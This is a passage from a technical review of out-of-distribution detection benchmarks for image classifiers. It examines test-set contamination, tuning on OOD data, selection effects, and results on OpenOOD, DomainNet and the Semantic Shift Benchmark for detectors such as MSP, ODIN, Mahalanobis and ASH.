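Large gains on easy test sets can also inflate a benchmark's average. If a benchmark has three easy sets and one hard one, a detector that cuts FPR95 by 20 points on each easy set and does nothing on the hard one has an average gain of 15 points. For a reader who cares about the hard case, the result on the hard set is more informative than the average.

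Rozumnyi and colleagues also built a test set at the opposite extreme, using ImageNet-1K's own validation images. They searched for mislabelled pictures that really showed something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, labelled as an electric ray. They found 655 images that passed their checks. These pictures were collected through the same process as the familiar ones, so a detector cannot use a change of source to pick them out.

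With the same EVA02-L classifier, the best of the 21 detectors accepted 65.0% of these images, compared with 1.2% of the plants. Image source can't explain all of this gap. ImageNet's annotators had already accepted every picture in the set as a member of a known class, so these images fool people too. In 358 of the 655, the object is a close relative of the labelled class, such as a different breed or a near-identical instrument. The choice of detector also mattered little on images this hard. Rozumnyi and colleagues call the best detector's lead over the second-best marginal, at 2.1 points for ResNet-50 and 2.8 points for one of the largest networks they tried.

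A detector that does well on plants and textures can still fail on easier inputs. Bitterwolf and colleagues made 17 "unit tests" from simple synthetic pictures, such as plain black frames and noise, and counted a test as failed if the detector accepted more than 10% of the pictures. With a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, Mahalanobis and ViM accepted all of the black, white and grey frames, while MSP accepted none. Across 26 classifiers, Mahalanobis, relative Mahalanobis and ViM each failed several unit tests on at least 21. These failures have some practical importance, since a camera with its lens cap on produces black frames. They also make it hard to treat a good score on Textures as evidence that a detector can detect unfamiliar images in general.

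Test sets can also be too hard. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that some benchmarks are trivial while others contain images that a classifier has no means of detecting. Their example is an unseen breed of dog. ImageNet-1K includes many dog breeds as classes, so a network trained on it must learn the features that distinguish them, and an unseen breed is a fair test. CIFAR-10 has a single class for dogs, so training on it doesn't require those features, and calling a new breed "OOD" would be unreasonable. A test set full of such images pushes every detector towards 50% AUROC and hides real differences between them. Long and colleagues conclude from their own constructed datasets that the choice of OOD images affects the results more than the choice of detector does.

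### Test images that contain familiar objects

A new-class test set should contain no objects from the training classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked this for ImageNet-1K by drawing 400 random images from each of the common test sets and looking at every one. They left out unclear cases, which made up at most 6.7% of any sample, and calculated the contamination rate from the rest:

| Test set | What it contains | Images with ImageNet-1K objects |
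|---|---|---|
| Places | Scene photographs | 59.5% |
| Species | Wildlife photographs | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | ImageNet-21K categories | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | ImageNet-21K categories | 41.6% |
| COOD | ImageNet-21K categories | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 1,000 random ImageNet-21K categories | 32.1% |
| 360OpenSet | 360 classes from ImageNet's 2010 contest | 26.9% |
| Textures | 47 kinds of pattern | 25.6% |
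| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K images that misled a ResNet-50 | 20.2% |
| Textures43 | Textures without four overlapping patterns | 20.0% |
| OpenImage-O | Varied photographs | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 110 plant species | 2.5% |

With 400 images, the sampling error on a rate near 50% is about 5 points either way, so the order of the top three is uncertain, but the scale of the problem is clear. More than half of the images in Places show familiar objects, and the original ReAct paper included both Places and Textures among its test sets.

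Some of the contamination was visible from the labels. Places has a category "hayfield" and ImageNet has a class "hay". The largest group in Species is fungi, which largely coincides with ImageNet's "mushroom". Comparing category names can't reveal the rest, which depends on what else is in the picture. The "striped" images in Textures often show zebras, and photographs of a table knife often include a plate.

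Yang and colleagues found more faults of both sorts. ImageNet-O includes "pastry dough", although ImageNet-1K already has the class "dough", and Species includes a kind of agaric mushroom, although "agaric" is a training class. COOD has the category "basin" (the landscape feature), and ImageNet-1K has "lakeside". The two are far apart in WordNet, but many of their photographs are impossible to tell apart by eye, so a "basin" image labelled OOD can show the same kind of scene as the training images.

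The effect on a detector's score is easy to work out for AUROC, because AUROC is an average over pairs of one ID image and one supposed OOD image. Let c be the contaminated share of the OOD images. Let A be the AUROC on the true OOD images and B the AUROC on the contaminated ones. Then

observed AUROC = (1 − c)A + cB

A contaminated image shows a familiar class, so an ideal detector would score it like any other in-distribution image, and the AUROC on contaminated images (B) would be about 0.5. If 20% of the out-of-distribution test images are contaminated (c = 0.2) and the AUROC on the rest (A) is 0.9, the observed AUROC is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. Contamination therefore lowers the AUROC by 8 points, even though the detector scored the contaminated images correctly.

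Now take a second detector that is no better on true OOD images, so A is still 0.9, but whose scores also depend on the source of the photographs. It gives low scores to pictures from the test collection even when they show familiar objects, which raises B to 0.7. Its observed AUROC is 0.72 + 0.14 = 0.86, a gain of 4 points that comes entirely from flagging images it should have accepted. Contamination can also hide a real improvement. A third detector might raise A to 0.92 but give the contaminated images slightly higher scores than typical ID images, so that B is 0.4. Its observed AUROC is 0.816, which ranks it below the first detector even though it is better at detecting true OOD images.

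The same formula applies to gains. If one detector's advantage over another is ΔA on clean images and ΔB on contaminated ones, the observed advantage is (1 − c)ΔA + cΔB, where c is the share of images that are contaminated. Contamination therefore exaggerates the gain only when ΔB is larger than ΔA. If the detector has no advantage on contaminated images, contamination makes its gain look smaller.

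Bitterwolf and colleagues measured this directly for their ViT, with FPR95 in place of AUROC. They ran MSP and Mahalanobis on the full samples and again after removing the contaminated and unclear images:

| Test set | Detector | FPR95, full sample | FPR95, cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | MSP | 59.5% | 39.9% |
| Places | Mahalanobis | 58.3% | 32.0% |
| Species | MSP | 66.2% | 40.7% |
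| Species | Mahalanobis | 49.5% | 16.3% |

Removing the contaminated images helped Mahalanobis more than MSP on all four test sets in this comparison, so here the contamination understated Mahalanobis's gain over MSP. On Places, its lead is 1.2 points on the full sample, which looks like a tie, and 7.9 points on the cleaned sample. On Species, its lead grows from 16.7 points to 24.4.

FPR95 is also an average over the test images, so one can work out the rate on the contaminated ones. In Places, both detectors accepted roughly three quarters of the contaminated images, and these correct acceptances were counted as errors. In Species, MSP accepted about 85% and Mahalanobis about 75%. Mahalanobis therefore flagged more familiar objects in wildlife photographs, which may be because it reacts to the source of the images or because the objects were small or half-hidden. Even so, its advantage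 was about 11 points on those images and 24 points on the clean ones, so mixing the two still made its gain look smaller.

These results come from one strong classifier and two detectors, so they don't settle how contamination affected the gains in older papers, which mostly used weaker networks. A weak classifier often misses the familiar object in the background and gives a low confidence, which the test counts as a correct detection. In one of Bitterwolf and colleagues' examples, the ViT correctly recognises a pole beside an empty desert road, and its confidence is counted as an error, while a ResNet-50 misses the pole and is marked right. Contamination makes the old comparisons unreliable, but the available measurements don't show that it always made complex detectors look better.

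The ID images have a smaller labelling problem. Rozumnyi and colleagues confirmed that 655 images in ImageNet's validation set, or 1.3%, are mislabelled. They left another 980 unresolved because the annotators couldn't settle on a label, so the true number of faulty images may be higher. If a detector with a true AUROC of 90% cannot tell the 655 confirmed images from the OOD ones, its measured AUROC falls by about half a point. That hardly matters for a 10-point gain, but it could matter when two detectors differ by a few tenths of a point.

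### Settings tuned on the test data

Several early papers, including ODIN's, tuned their detectors' settings using images from the test datasets. Zhang and colleagues name the Mahalanobis paper as another example and warn that this practice leads to overoptimistic results.

Tuning a detector separately for each test dataset uses information that an engineer would not have. If one size of perturbation works best against house numbers and another against scene photographs, a researcher can report both best cases. An engineer has to choose one setting before seeing any unfamiliar inputs and use it on all of them. MSP has no settings to tune, so the comparison favours detectors with more settings.

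Tajwar and colleagues explain that the original Mahalanobis detector added up distances from every layer of the network and used OOD samples to choose each layer's weight. In their own comparison, they used only the distance from the penultimate layer.

They also ran the comparison twice, once with standard settings and once with settings tuned on OOD samples. They did this for classifiers trained on all the data and for classifiers trained on a tenth of it. The table gives the number of dataset pairs, out of 16, on which each detector had a higher AUROC than MSP:

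| Training data | Settings | ODIN ahead of MSP | Mahalanobis ahead of MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Standard | 14 | 14 |
| All | Tuned on OOD samples | 14 | 14 |
| One tenth | Standard | 13 | 7 |
| One tenth | Tuned on OOD samples | 16 | 10 |

With the full training data, tuning on OOD samples did not increase the number of pairs on which either detector beat MSP. This is evidence that tuning did not create the gains, though it may have made them larger, which a count of wins cannot show. With little training data, tuning gave each detector three more wins, and Mahalanobis went from narrowly losing to MSP to narrowly beating it. The tuned results alone would therefore be misleading about how Mahalanobis performs without OOD samples.

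Leaks of this kind are easy to introduce by accident. Zhang and colleagues report one in the first version of their OpenOOD benchmark. That version supplied OOD training images for methods that learn from examples of unfamiliar data, but some of the classes in those images also appeared in the OOD test set, which turned the task into ordinary supervised classification for those methods. MSP and other post-hoc detectors do not train on such images, so the leak did not affect them directly, but it would have made them look worse by comparison.

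### Choosing the datasets and the winner

The 16 pairs in Tajwar and colleagues' experiment came from three training sets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN) and seven OOD sets, which also included faces and scenes. No detector won on every pair. With all the training data, Mahalanobis was ahead of ODIN on 12 pairs and behind on 4. With a tenth of the data, it was ahead on only 3. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the change to the covariance matrix, which takes many images to estimate well. A paper that used all the training data but tested only the four pairs on which ODIN led could have reported its results accurately and still concluded that ODIN was the better detector.

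To show that such reversals are not just noise, they built two artificial datasets with only two features per example. In one, the OOD points lie far from all the training points and from the boundary between the two known classes. Because confidence grows with distance from the boundary, MSP ranks every OOD point as more familiar than any ID point and gets an AUROC of 0%. A detector that measures distance to the nearest training point gets 100%.

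In the other dataset, the OOD points sit close to the boundary, and a few stray ID points lie next to them. MSP gets 100% here. The distance-based detector gets 32.5%, because the stray training points are so close to the OOD points that it treats them as familiar. Both methods classify the ID test points perfectly in both datasets, so a user couldn't use ordinary accuracy to choose between the detectors. A new class that resembles two known classes is probably more like the second dataset, while a picture of something entirely different is more like the first. Consistent with this, Tajwar and colleagues cite earlier work in which MSP did better than Mahalanobis when the ID and OOD data were very similar.

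When results vary this much, the choice of test sets can produce a gain by itself. Suppose a detector is no better than MSP on average, but its advantage varies between test sets with a standard deviation of 3 AUROC points. If a researcher tries ten test sets and reports the five most favourable, the expected average gain in the paper is about 2.2 points. This can happen without dishonesty, because researchers may drop a dataset that seems badly made, and they're more likely to look for flaws in it when the results disappoint. The choice of classifier can have the same effect. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that Mahalanobis was the best detector of all with one pre-trained ViT but often did worse with other models.

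Selection also exaggerates gains across a whole field. Suppose 20 groups each propose a detector exactly as good as MSP, and each measured difference from MSP has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 AUROC point. On average, the best of the 20 will appear about 1.9 points better than MSP. Its average gain on a fresh test set would be zero. By then, however, it may already be considered the state of the art, and other researchers will try to beat its published score.

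Assuming independent errors makes the argument look stronger than it is. Detectors that share a classifier and test images also share much of their random error, which brings the best result closer to the rest. Large test sets also reduce random error. Rozumnyi and colleagues show that, with the ID threshold held fixed, the standard error of FPR95 from sampling n OOD images is at most 1/(2√n), or about 2 percentage points for their 655 images and half a point for 10,000. Retraining the classifier or changing the test sets adds variation that more images won't remove.

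Chance selection of this size cannot explain ODIN's 30-point improvement in FPR95, but it could explain many of the one- or two-point gains that later detectors have over each other. How often it did is unknown, because researchers rarely list the datasets, classifiers and settings they tried and left out. The variation between test sets is well documented and persists. When Rozumnyi and colleagues ran their 21 detectors on 15 test sets with a single classifier, seven detectors each came first on at least one test set.

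## Head-to-head comparisons on shared benchmarks

A shared benchmark fixes the test sets, classifiers and tuning data in advance, so researchers who propose a detector can't pick the ones that suit it. OpenOOD, the best-known such benchmark for image classifiers, was a response to inconsistent testing. Zhang and colleagues compared the evaluation settings of more than 100 recent papers from leading conferences and found no consistent pattern in the datasets used. The first version of OpenOOD, from 2022, covered mostly small datasets and trained each classifier only once. Version 1.5 added large-scale tests and repeated training runs.

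### The design of OpenOOD v1.5

The benchmark has four ID datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-200, a subset with 200 of ImageNet-1K's classes. Each has a near-OOD and a far-OOD group. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 serve as OOD data for each other, and their groups are otherwise the same. The two ImageNet datasets share the same groups, with SSB-hard and NINCO as near-OOD. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places because they overlapped with the CIFAR classes.

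For the three smaller datasets, the scores are averages over three training runs of a ResNet-18 with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The ImageNet-1K scores come from a single public ResNet-50, so they don't show how much results would vary with retraining.

Detectors with adjustable settings are tuned to maximise AUROC on separate validation images, whose classes don't appear in the OOD test sets. However, these images come from OpenImage-O and Tiny ImageNet, which also supply test images, so a detector could learn to recognise a collection during tuning.

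Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how much of a scoring rule's gain comes from having seen the particular OOD dataset it is tested on. They fitted rules on half of a dataset, tested them on the other half, and compared the results with those of rules fitted only on other OOD datasets. When a rule with one constant was tuned on OpenOOD's validation images, its gain was not inflated in this way. Larger fits generalised badly. For example, a linear rule fitted to the features of CIFAR-100 classifiers reached an AUROC of 94.5% on the dataset it had seen but 74.7% on unseen ones, below the 80.8% of a rule with nothing to fit. OpenOOD's tuning procedure therefore looks safe for detectors with a single setting, but not for detectors that learn many weights from OOD images.

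### Near-OOD and far-OOD results

The table gives AUROC, in per cent, for MSP and ten other detectors from Zhang and colleagues' comparison:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-100 near | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-1K near | ImageNet-1K far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03 | 80.27 | 83.34 | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| Temperature scaling | 88.09 | 80.90 | 83.69 | 77.14 | 87.56 |
| ODIN | 82.87 | 79.90 | 80.27 | 74.75 | 89.47 |
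| Maximum logit | 87.52 | 81.05 | 82.90 | 76.46 | 89.57 |
| Energy | 87.58 | 80.91 | 82.50 | 75.89 | 89.47 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.20 | 58.69 | 61.93 | 55.44 | 74.25 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.80 | 80.15 | 82.57 | 76.99 | 86.38 |
| kNN | 90.64 | 80.18 | 81.57 | 71.10 | 90.18 |
| ViM | 88.68 | 74.98 | 78.68 | 72.08 | 92.68 |
| ReAct | 87.11 | 80.77 | 81.87 | 77.38 | 93.67 |
| ASH | 75.27 | 78.20 | 82.38 | 78.17 | 95.74 |

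On ImageNet-1K, ASH has the highest AUROC in both groups, beating MSP by 10.51 points on far-OOD but only 2.15 on near-OOD. The relative difference is even larger because MSP has less room for improvement on far-OOD. ASH removes about 71% of MSP's wrongly ranked pairs there, compared with 9% on near-OOD.

Most of the other detectors follow the same pattern. Of the 18 post-hoc alternatives to MSP with ImageNet-1K results in the full comparison, 14 beat MSP on far-OOD but only 6 do on near-OOD. Energy, kNN and ViM each beat MSP by at least 4 points on far-OOD but trail it on near-OOD. A paper that reported only far-OOD results could have called any of these three a large improvement.

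Few alternatives beat MSP at near-OOD detection on the smaller datasets too: 4 of 19 on CIFAR-10, 4 on CIFAR-100 and 1 on ImageNet-200. The largest gain is on CIFAR-10, where kNN leads MSP by 2.61 points, about ten times the standard deviation between training runs. On CIFAR-100, the best alternative, the maximum logit, leads by 0.78 points. The methods that beat MSP also change from one dataset to another. ASH is almost 13 points behind MSP on CIFAR-10's near-OOD group, and kNN is 5 points behind on ImageNet-1K's.

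Temperature scaling is the only alternative that beats MSP on ImageNet-200, at 83.69% to 83.34%. It is also the only one that beats MSP in all four near groups, although its 0.06-point lead on CIFAR-10 is well within the variation between runs. The ImageNet-200 lead is also small and depends on the measure, since *RankOOD* (2025), which proposes a training method, lists a near-OOD FPR95 of 54.8% for both.

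Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a number, is still the better baseline because it uses softmax confidence and needs no OOD data. On ImageNet-1K, it accounts for about half of the near-OOD gain that ASH appears to get from editing the activations (1.12 of 2.15 points). On far-OOD, ASH leads temperature scaling by 8.18 points.

OpenOOD v1.5 also has a "full-spectrum" test, which adds images with covariate shift to the ID side: corrupted photographs, drawings and other renditions, and a newly collected set of ordinary photographs. A detector should accept all of these as familiar. Most detectors' near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K fell by more than 10%. MSP fell from 76.02% to 60.79% and GradNorm from 72.96% to 62.70%, which put GradNorm ahead. So MSP also reacts strongly to changes in appearance. (The classifier's accuracy fell from 76% to 54% on this mixture, so many of the low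 confidences would have accompanied real mistakes.)

### SSB-hard and NINCO

The near-OOD average for ImageNet-1K combines two test sets with very different results. Park and colleagues report each set separately in the June 2026 paper that introduced FOLD. They used OpenOOD's ResNet-50 and copied the older detectors' results from OpenOOD v1.5, so only the FOLD results are new, and the others are not a replication.

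| Detector | SSB-hard AUROC | SSB-hard FPR95 | NINCO AUROC | NINCO FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 72.09 | 74.49 | 79.95 | 56.88 |
| Temperature scaling | 72.87 | 73.90 | 81.41 | 55.10 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 71.77 | 77.88 | 82.22 | 52.20 |
| kNN | 62.57 | 83.36 | 79.64 | 58.39 |
| ReAct | 73.03 | 77.55 | 81.73 | 55.82 |
| ASH | 72.89 | 73.66 | 83.45 | 52.97 |
| FOLD | 73.95 | 73.37 | 82.83 | 52.16 |

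ASH gains 3.50 points of AUROC over MSP on NINCO but only 0.80 on SSB-hard. Temperature scaling gains 0.78 over MSP on SSB-hard, so ASH beats temperature-scaled softmax there by only 0.02 points. kNN roughly ties with MSP on NINCO and is almost 10 points behind on SSB-hard.

On SSB-hard, ReAct beats MSP in AUROC (73.03% against 72.09%) but does worse in FPR95 (77.55% against 74.49%, where lower is better). OpenOOD defines FPR95 as the share of ID images wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the OOD images. FPR95 therefore depends on the OOD images that look most familiar, and many of those in SSB-hard are probably mislabelled.

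Bitterwolf and colleagues found ImageNet-1K objects in 41.6% of the SSB-hard images they could judge. A perfect detector would score those images as familiar, so its AUROC would be only 0.584 × 1 + 0.416 × 0.5, or 79.2%. MSP is already within about 7 points of that, so no detector could show a large gain on this set by recognising new classes better.

FPR95 is even harder to interpret. To catch 95% of the supposed OOD images, a perfect detector would have to flag all of the truly new ones and 88% of the mislabelled ones, so it would also flag about 88% of ordinary ID images. MSP's FPR95 of 74.49% is better than the perfect detector's, which is possible only because MSP gives the mislabelled images lower scores than typical ID images, perhaps because the familiar object is small or partly hidden. ReAct's 3-point loss to MSP on this measure is therefore poor evidence about new classes.

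NINCO doesn't have this problem because its makers checked every image, but many of its photographs come from a different source than ImageNet's. SSB-hard comes from ImageNet's parent collection, so its images should look more like the training images. The gains are larger on NINCO, and either its clean labels or its bigger change of source could be the reason.

### Results with transformers

Zhang and colleagues also ran the detectors on two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, and found no noticeable improvement in OOD detection over ResNet-50. They had expected one because both transformers classify ImageNet-1K more accurately (81.1% and 81.6%, compared with 76.2%) and detection often improves with accuracy. ASH and ReAct, the two best detectors on ResNet-50, did much worse on the transformers, while relative Mahalanobis did much better. Zhang and colleagues suspect that most post-hoc detectors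 suit convolutional networks because researchers designed them on such networks.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, give the near-OOD AUROC for the same three architectures. Their table includes Mahalanobis++, which divides each feature vector by its length before computing the Mahalanobis distance:

| Detector | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02 | 73.52 | 76.75 |
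| GEN | 76.85 | 76.30 | 78.97 |
| Energy | 75.89 | 62.41 | 73.23 |
| ReAct | 77.38 | 69.26 | 75.64 |
| ASH | 78.17 | 53.21 | 46.47 |
| ViM | 72.04 | 77.03 | 75.31 |
| Mahalanobis | 55.44 | 79.03 | 75.20 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 76.71 | 79.99 | 78.22 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 74.71 | 79.87 | 78.92 |

ASH performs well with ResNet-50, but it is barely better than chance with ViT-B/16 and worse than chance with Swin-T.

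The ViT results are also the best evidence on OpenOOD that a more complex detector can beat MSP by a wide margin on near-OOD. Relative Mahalanobis leads MSP by 6.47 points on near-OOD, almost as much as its 6.57-point lead on the easier far-OOD group. MSP is unusually weak on this network, which makes the gain easier to achieve, but relative Mahalanobis's 80.0% on near-OOD is still higher than ASH's 78.2% on ResNet-50.

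GEN is the most dependable of these detectors. It uses only the softmax probabilities, yet it beats MSP on all three networks, by 0.83, 2.78 and 2.22 points. Energy uses the logits, including the overall level that softmax discards, but it trails MSP on all three, by 11 points on the ViT. Discarding that level therefore doesn't seem to be MSP's main weakness, at least on these networks.

The same table shows how much a baseline can depend on who runs it. Shin and Kim's near-OOD figures for MSP and ASH on ResNet-50 exactly match those Zhang and colleagues report in OpenOOD v1.5, but their kNN figure is 68.56% rather than 71.10%, so they seem to have rerun at least some of the detectors. This 2.5-point difference is larger than ASH's near-OOD gain over MSP.

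### The strongest recent results

Several later papers report higher near-OOD scores than any in the OpenOOD v1.5 table above. SCALE, from 2023, has a near-OOD AUROC of 81.36% on ResNet-50, 5.34 points above MSP. The AUROC comes from HyperAI's *Out Of Distribution Detection On Near Ood*, a listing of published results, which credits it to the paper that proposed SCALE. On far-OOD, Wizwand's *OOD Detection on ImageNet-1K Far-OOD 1.0 (test)* lists SCALE at 96.53%, 11.30 points above MSP.

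HyperAI also lists ISH, from the same paper, at 84.01%. ISH isn't comparable because it is a training-time method and its classifier has a different accuracy (76.74% instead of 76.18%). Changing the classifier can also raise an existing detector's score. Zhang and colleagues got 82.16% by applying ASH to a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix data augmentation.

Shin and Kim add an extra signal, called PLUS, to an existing detector. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each feature vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. For each class, they keep the 16 directions that its training images activate most. PLUS measures how far a new image lies from the average of its predicted class along those directions, relative to how much that class normally varies. Shin and Kim use ID images to put this distance and the detector's score on a common scale, then add half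 of the distance to the score.

PLUS raised near-OOD AUROC in all 126 combinations of 18 detectors and seven networks. On ResNet-50, it raised MSP from 76.02% to 79.30% and ASH from 78.17% to 81.34%. Sixteen random directions gave no near-OOD gain over Mahalanobis++, which suggests that the class-specific directions matter. PLUS uses no OOD images for tuning, and its near-OOD gain on MSP of 3.28 points is not far below its far-OOD gain of 4.41 points. These results, if other groups can reproduce them, are good evidence that the features contain information about new classes that softmax confidence misses.

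| Detector on ResNet-50 | Near-OOD AUROC | Gain over MSP | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 77.14 | 1.12 | Benchmark's makers |
| ASH | 78.17 | 2.15 | Benchmark's makers |
| FOLD | 78.39 | 2.37 | Its proposers |
| FOLD with ReAct | 78.95 | 2.93 | FOLD's proposers |
| MSP with PLUS | 79.30 | 3.28 | PLUS's proposers |
| ASH with PLUS | 81.34 | 5.32 | PLUS's proposers |
| SCALE | 81.36 | 5.34 | Its proposers |

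Every gain above 2.15 points was reported by the people who proposed the method. The test images are public and fixed, so this doesn't make the figures wrong, but proposers choose the final version of their method and when to stop improving it. The best 2026 result in the table only ties with SCALE, a method from 2023.

FOLD's gain depends on having OOD images for tuning. Park and colleagues chose its one setting, α, using OpenOOD's OOD validation images. AutoFOLD, which chooses α from ID images alone, averages 76.56% on the near group, behind temperature scaling. It scores below plain MSP when combined with ReAct or ASH. Lee and Kang's results suggest that tuning one constant this way doesn't inflate the score, but an engineer without suitable OOD images shouldn't expect FOLD's published gain.

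The closest to an outside check on SCALE is a study by Rozumnyi and colleagues, who tested it among 21 detectors. On their test set of mislabelled ImageNet photographs, Mahalanobis++ or its relative version had the lowest FPR95 on six of the eight classifiers. SCALE's high score on ResNet-50 therefore doesn't carry over to most of the networks and images in that study.

### Whether the grouping explains the small gains

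Zhang and colleagues sorted the ImageNet test sets into near-OOD and far-OOD by how well existing detectors did on them. One could object that this sorting itself produces the small near-OOD gains. Suppose MSP scores 80% on two test sets, and newer detectors average 82% on one and 92% on the other. The first set would be labelled near-OOD and the second far-OOD. The near-OOD gain would then be 2 points and the far-OOD gain 12 points, whatever the images contain.

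One way to test the objection is to sort the sets by MSP alone, which leaves the newer detectors' gains out of the sorting. Park and colleagues' breakdown makes this possible. The table shows MSP's AUROC on each set and the other detectors' gain or loss relative to it, in points:

| Test set | MSP | Maximum logit | kNN | ViM | ASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 72.09 | +0.42 | −9.52 | −6.55 | +0.80 |
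| NINCO | 79.95 | +0.46 | −0.31 | −1.32 | +3.50 |
| Textures | 82.43 | +5.96 | +14.66 | +15.54 | +14.47 |
| OpenImage-O | 84.86 | +4.31 | +2.18 | +5.64 | +8.40 |
| iNaturalist | 88.41 | +2.76 | −2.00 | +1.15 | +8.66 |

MSP alone produces the same two groups, so the split doesn't depend on the newer detectors. Difficulty doesn't explain the size of the gains. MSP's scores on NINCO and Textures are only 2.5 points apart, but ASH improves on MSP by 3.5 points on NINCO and 14.5 on Textures. kNN and ViM do slightly worse than MSP on NINCO and about 15 points better on Textures.

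Textures, the set least like ordinary photographs of objects, also strongly affects the far-OOD average. kNN's far-OOD gain over MSP is 4.95 points with Textures and 0.09 points without it.

Zhang and colleagues sorted the CIFAR OOD sets by content, so these benchmarks offer another test. CIFAR-100 shows the same pattern as ImageNet. The best near-OOD gain over MSP is 0.78 points, while relative Mahalanobis gains 5.16 points on far-OOD but slightly trails MSP on near-OOD. The pattern does not hold on CIFAR-10, where kNN gains 2.61 points on near-OOD and 2.23 on far-OOD.

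A third possibility is that tuning favours far-OOD on ImageNet, where the validation images come from a far-OOD set. This could affect ReAct or FOLD, but not the maximum logit, which has no settings to tune. The maximum logit still gains 4.34 points on far-OOD but only 0.44 on near-OOD.

The objection is partly right, because a test set full of mislabelled images will look difficult to every detector, so sorting by difficulty tends to put such sets in the near group. The gains on SSB-hard are small partly because of its labels. NINCO doesn't have this problem, and most of the difference between near-OOD and far-OOD gains remains there.

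CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come closest to testing new classes alone, because both are subsets of Tiny Images and so differ little in source. When the classifier is trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100, kNN beats MSP by 2.54 points of AUROC, and its FPR95 is 37.6% to MSP's 53.1%. With the datasets swapped, kNN trails MSP by 1.45 points of AUROC, and its FPR95 is 72.8% to MSP's 58.9%. The best detector in that direction, the maximum logit, beats MSP by 0.74 points.

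## Experiments that separate new classes from changes of image style

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images come from the same source, so a detector that tells them apart has few cues other than the objects. Separating them doesn't test how the detector responds to a familiar object in an unfamiliar style, and without that information it is hard to tell where a gain on an ordinary test set comes from. A few groups have therefore built tests that change class and style separately.

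### Photographs and drawings in DomainNet

Hsu and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2020. They trained a ResNet-34 on DomainNet photographs of 173 classes and tested it on photographs of the other 172 classes, and on sketches, infographics and quick line drawings of both halves. They used no OOD images for tuning. ODIN had a temperature of 1,000 and a perturbation size chosen on ID images, and Mahalanobis added up the distances from every layer with equal weights. The table gives AUROC, in per cent, averaged over three runs:

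| Test images | What changes | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, new classes | Class | 75.1 | 69.9 | 53.6 |
| Sketches, known classes | Style | 75.5 | 80.7 | 59.5 |
| Sketches, new classes | Both | 81.8 | 85.7 | 60.4 |
| Infographics, known classes | Style | 79.6 | 82.7 | 81.5 |
| Infographics, new classes | Both | 82.1 | 85.3 | 80.9 |
| Quick drawings, known classes | Style | 78.8 | 96.4 | 67.4 |
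| Quick drawings, new classes | Both | 80.5 | 96.9 | 66.1 |

ODIN beats MSP on all six sets with a change of style, and loses by 5.2 points on the photographs, where only the classes are new. Its lead also hardly depends on whether the drawn objects are new. On sketches, ODIN leads by 5.2 points for known classes and 3.9 for new ones. On infographics the leads are 3.1 and 3.2 points, and on quick drawings 17.6 and 16.4. A detector that recognised new classes better than MSP should pull further ahead when the drawings show new classes. ODIN's lead here therefore seems to come almost entirely from the style. (On quick drawings it already scores 96%, which leaves little room to pull ahead, but that excuse doesn't work for the sketches.)

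Mahalanobis is close to chance on new-class photographs but reaches 99.8% on uniform random noise, where MSP gets 54.7%. Hsu and colleagues' own detector, which isn't post-hoc because it needs a modified final layer, shows a similar split. It has the best score on all six sets of drawings and infographics but scores 5.3 points below MSP on the photographs.

The test has some weaknesses. It uses a crude version of Mahalanobis that adds up the scores from all layers with equal weights. The DomainNet classes are split into halves by class number, and Hsu and colleagues don't describe checking whether photographs from one half also contain objects from the other. When the threshold accepts 95% of ID images, MSP and ODIN each reject only about 15% of the new-class photographs, so both perform poorly at that setting and neither has an advantage.

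### The Semantic Shift Benchmark

Vaze, Han and colleagues built the Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB) in 2022 for open-set recognition. It has two ImageNet sets, SSB-easy and SSB-hard. The categories in SSB-hard are closer to the training classes in WordNet than those in SSB-easy.

The benchmark also has fine-grained parts, which are less well known and make a cleaner test. According to Wang and colleagues, the bird part divides the 200 species in the CUB collection into known and unknown, then divides the unknown species into easy and hard by comparing their visual attributes with those of the known species. An unknown bird that shares most of its markings with a known one counts as hard. There are similar parts for car models and aircraft. All the images in a part come from one collection with one kind of subject, so the change of source is small, and a bird photo rarely includes a second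 species.

The 2022 work also recommended the maximum logit over MSP, on the grounds that softmax throws away magnitude. Wang and colleagues later compared the two on ResNet-50 classifiers with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, averaging AUROC over five runs:

| New classes | MSP | Maximum logit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, easy | 80.16 | 80.28 | +0.12 |
| ImageNet, hard | 75.01 | 75.05 | +0.04 |
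| Birds, easy | 88.11 | 88.29 | +0.18 |
| Birds, hard | 79.43 | 79.33 | −0.10 |
| Cars, easy | 94.15 | 94.03 | −0.12 |
| Cars, hard | 82.34 | 82.24 | −0.10 |
| Aircraft, easy | 90.63 | 90.65 | +0.02 |
| Aircraft, hard | 82.55 | 82.55 | 0.00 |

The average difference is less than a hundredth of a point. Energy does no better. It beats MSP on three of the eight sets and trails it on five, and the two never differ by more than 0.7 points.

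Contamination could hide a real difference on the two ImageNet sets, which contain many familiar objects. It can't plausibly do so on the birds, cars and aircraft, where the two scores are just as close. (A further table in the same paper covers other networks, but many of its SSB figures match the ResNet-50 ones to the second decimal place, so it is safer not to count them as separate evidence.)

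### How ImageNet-OOD was made

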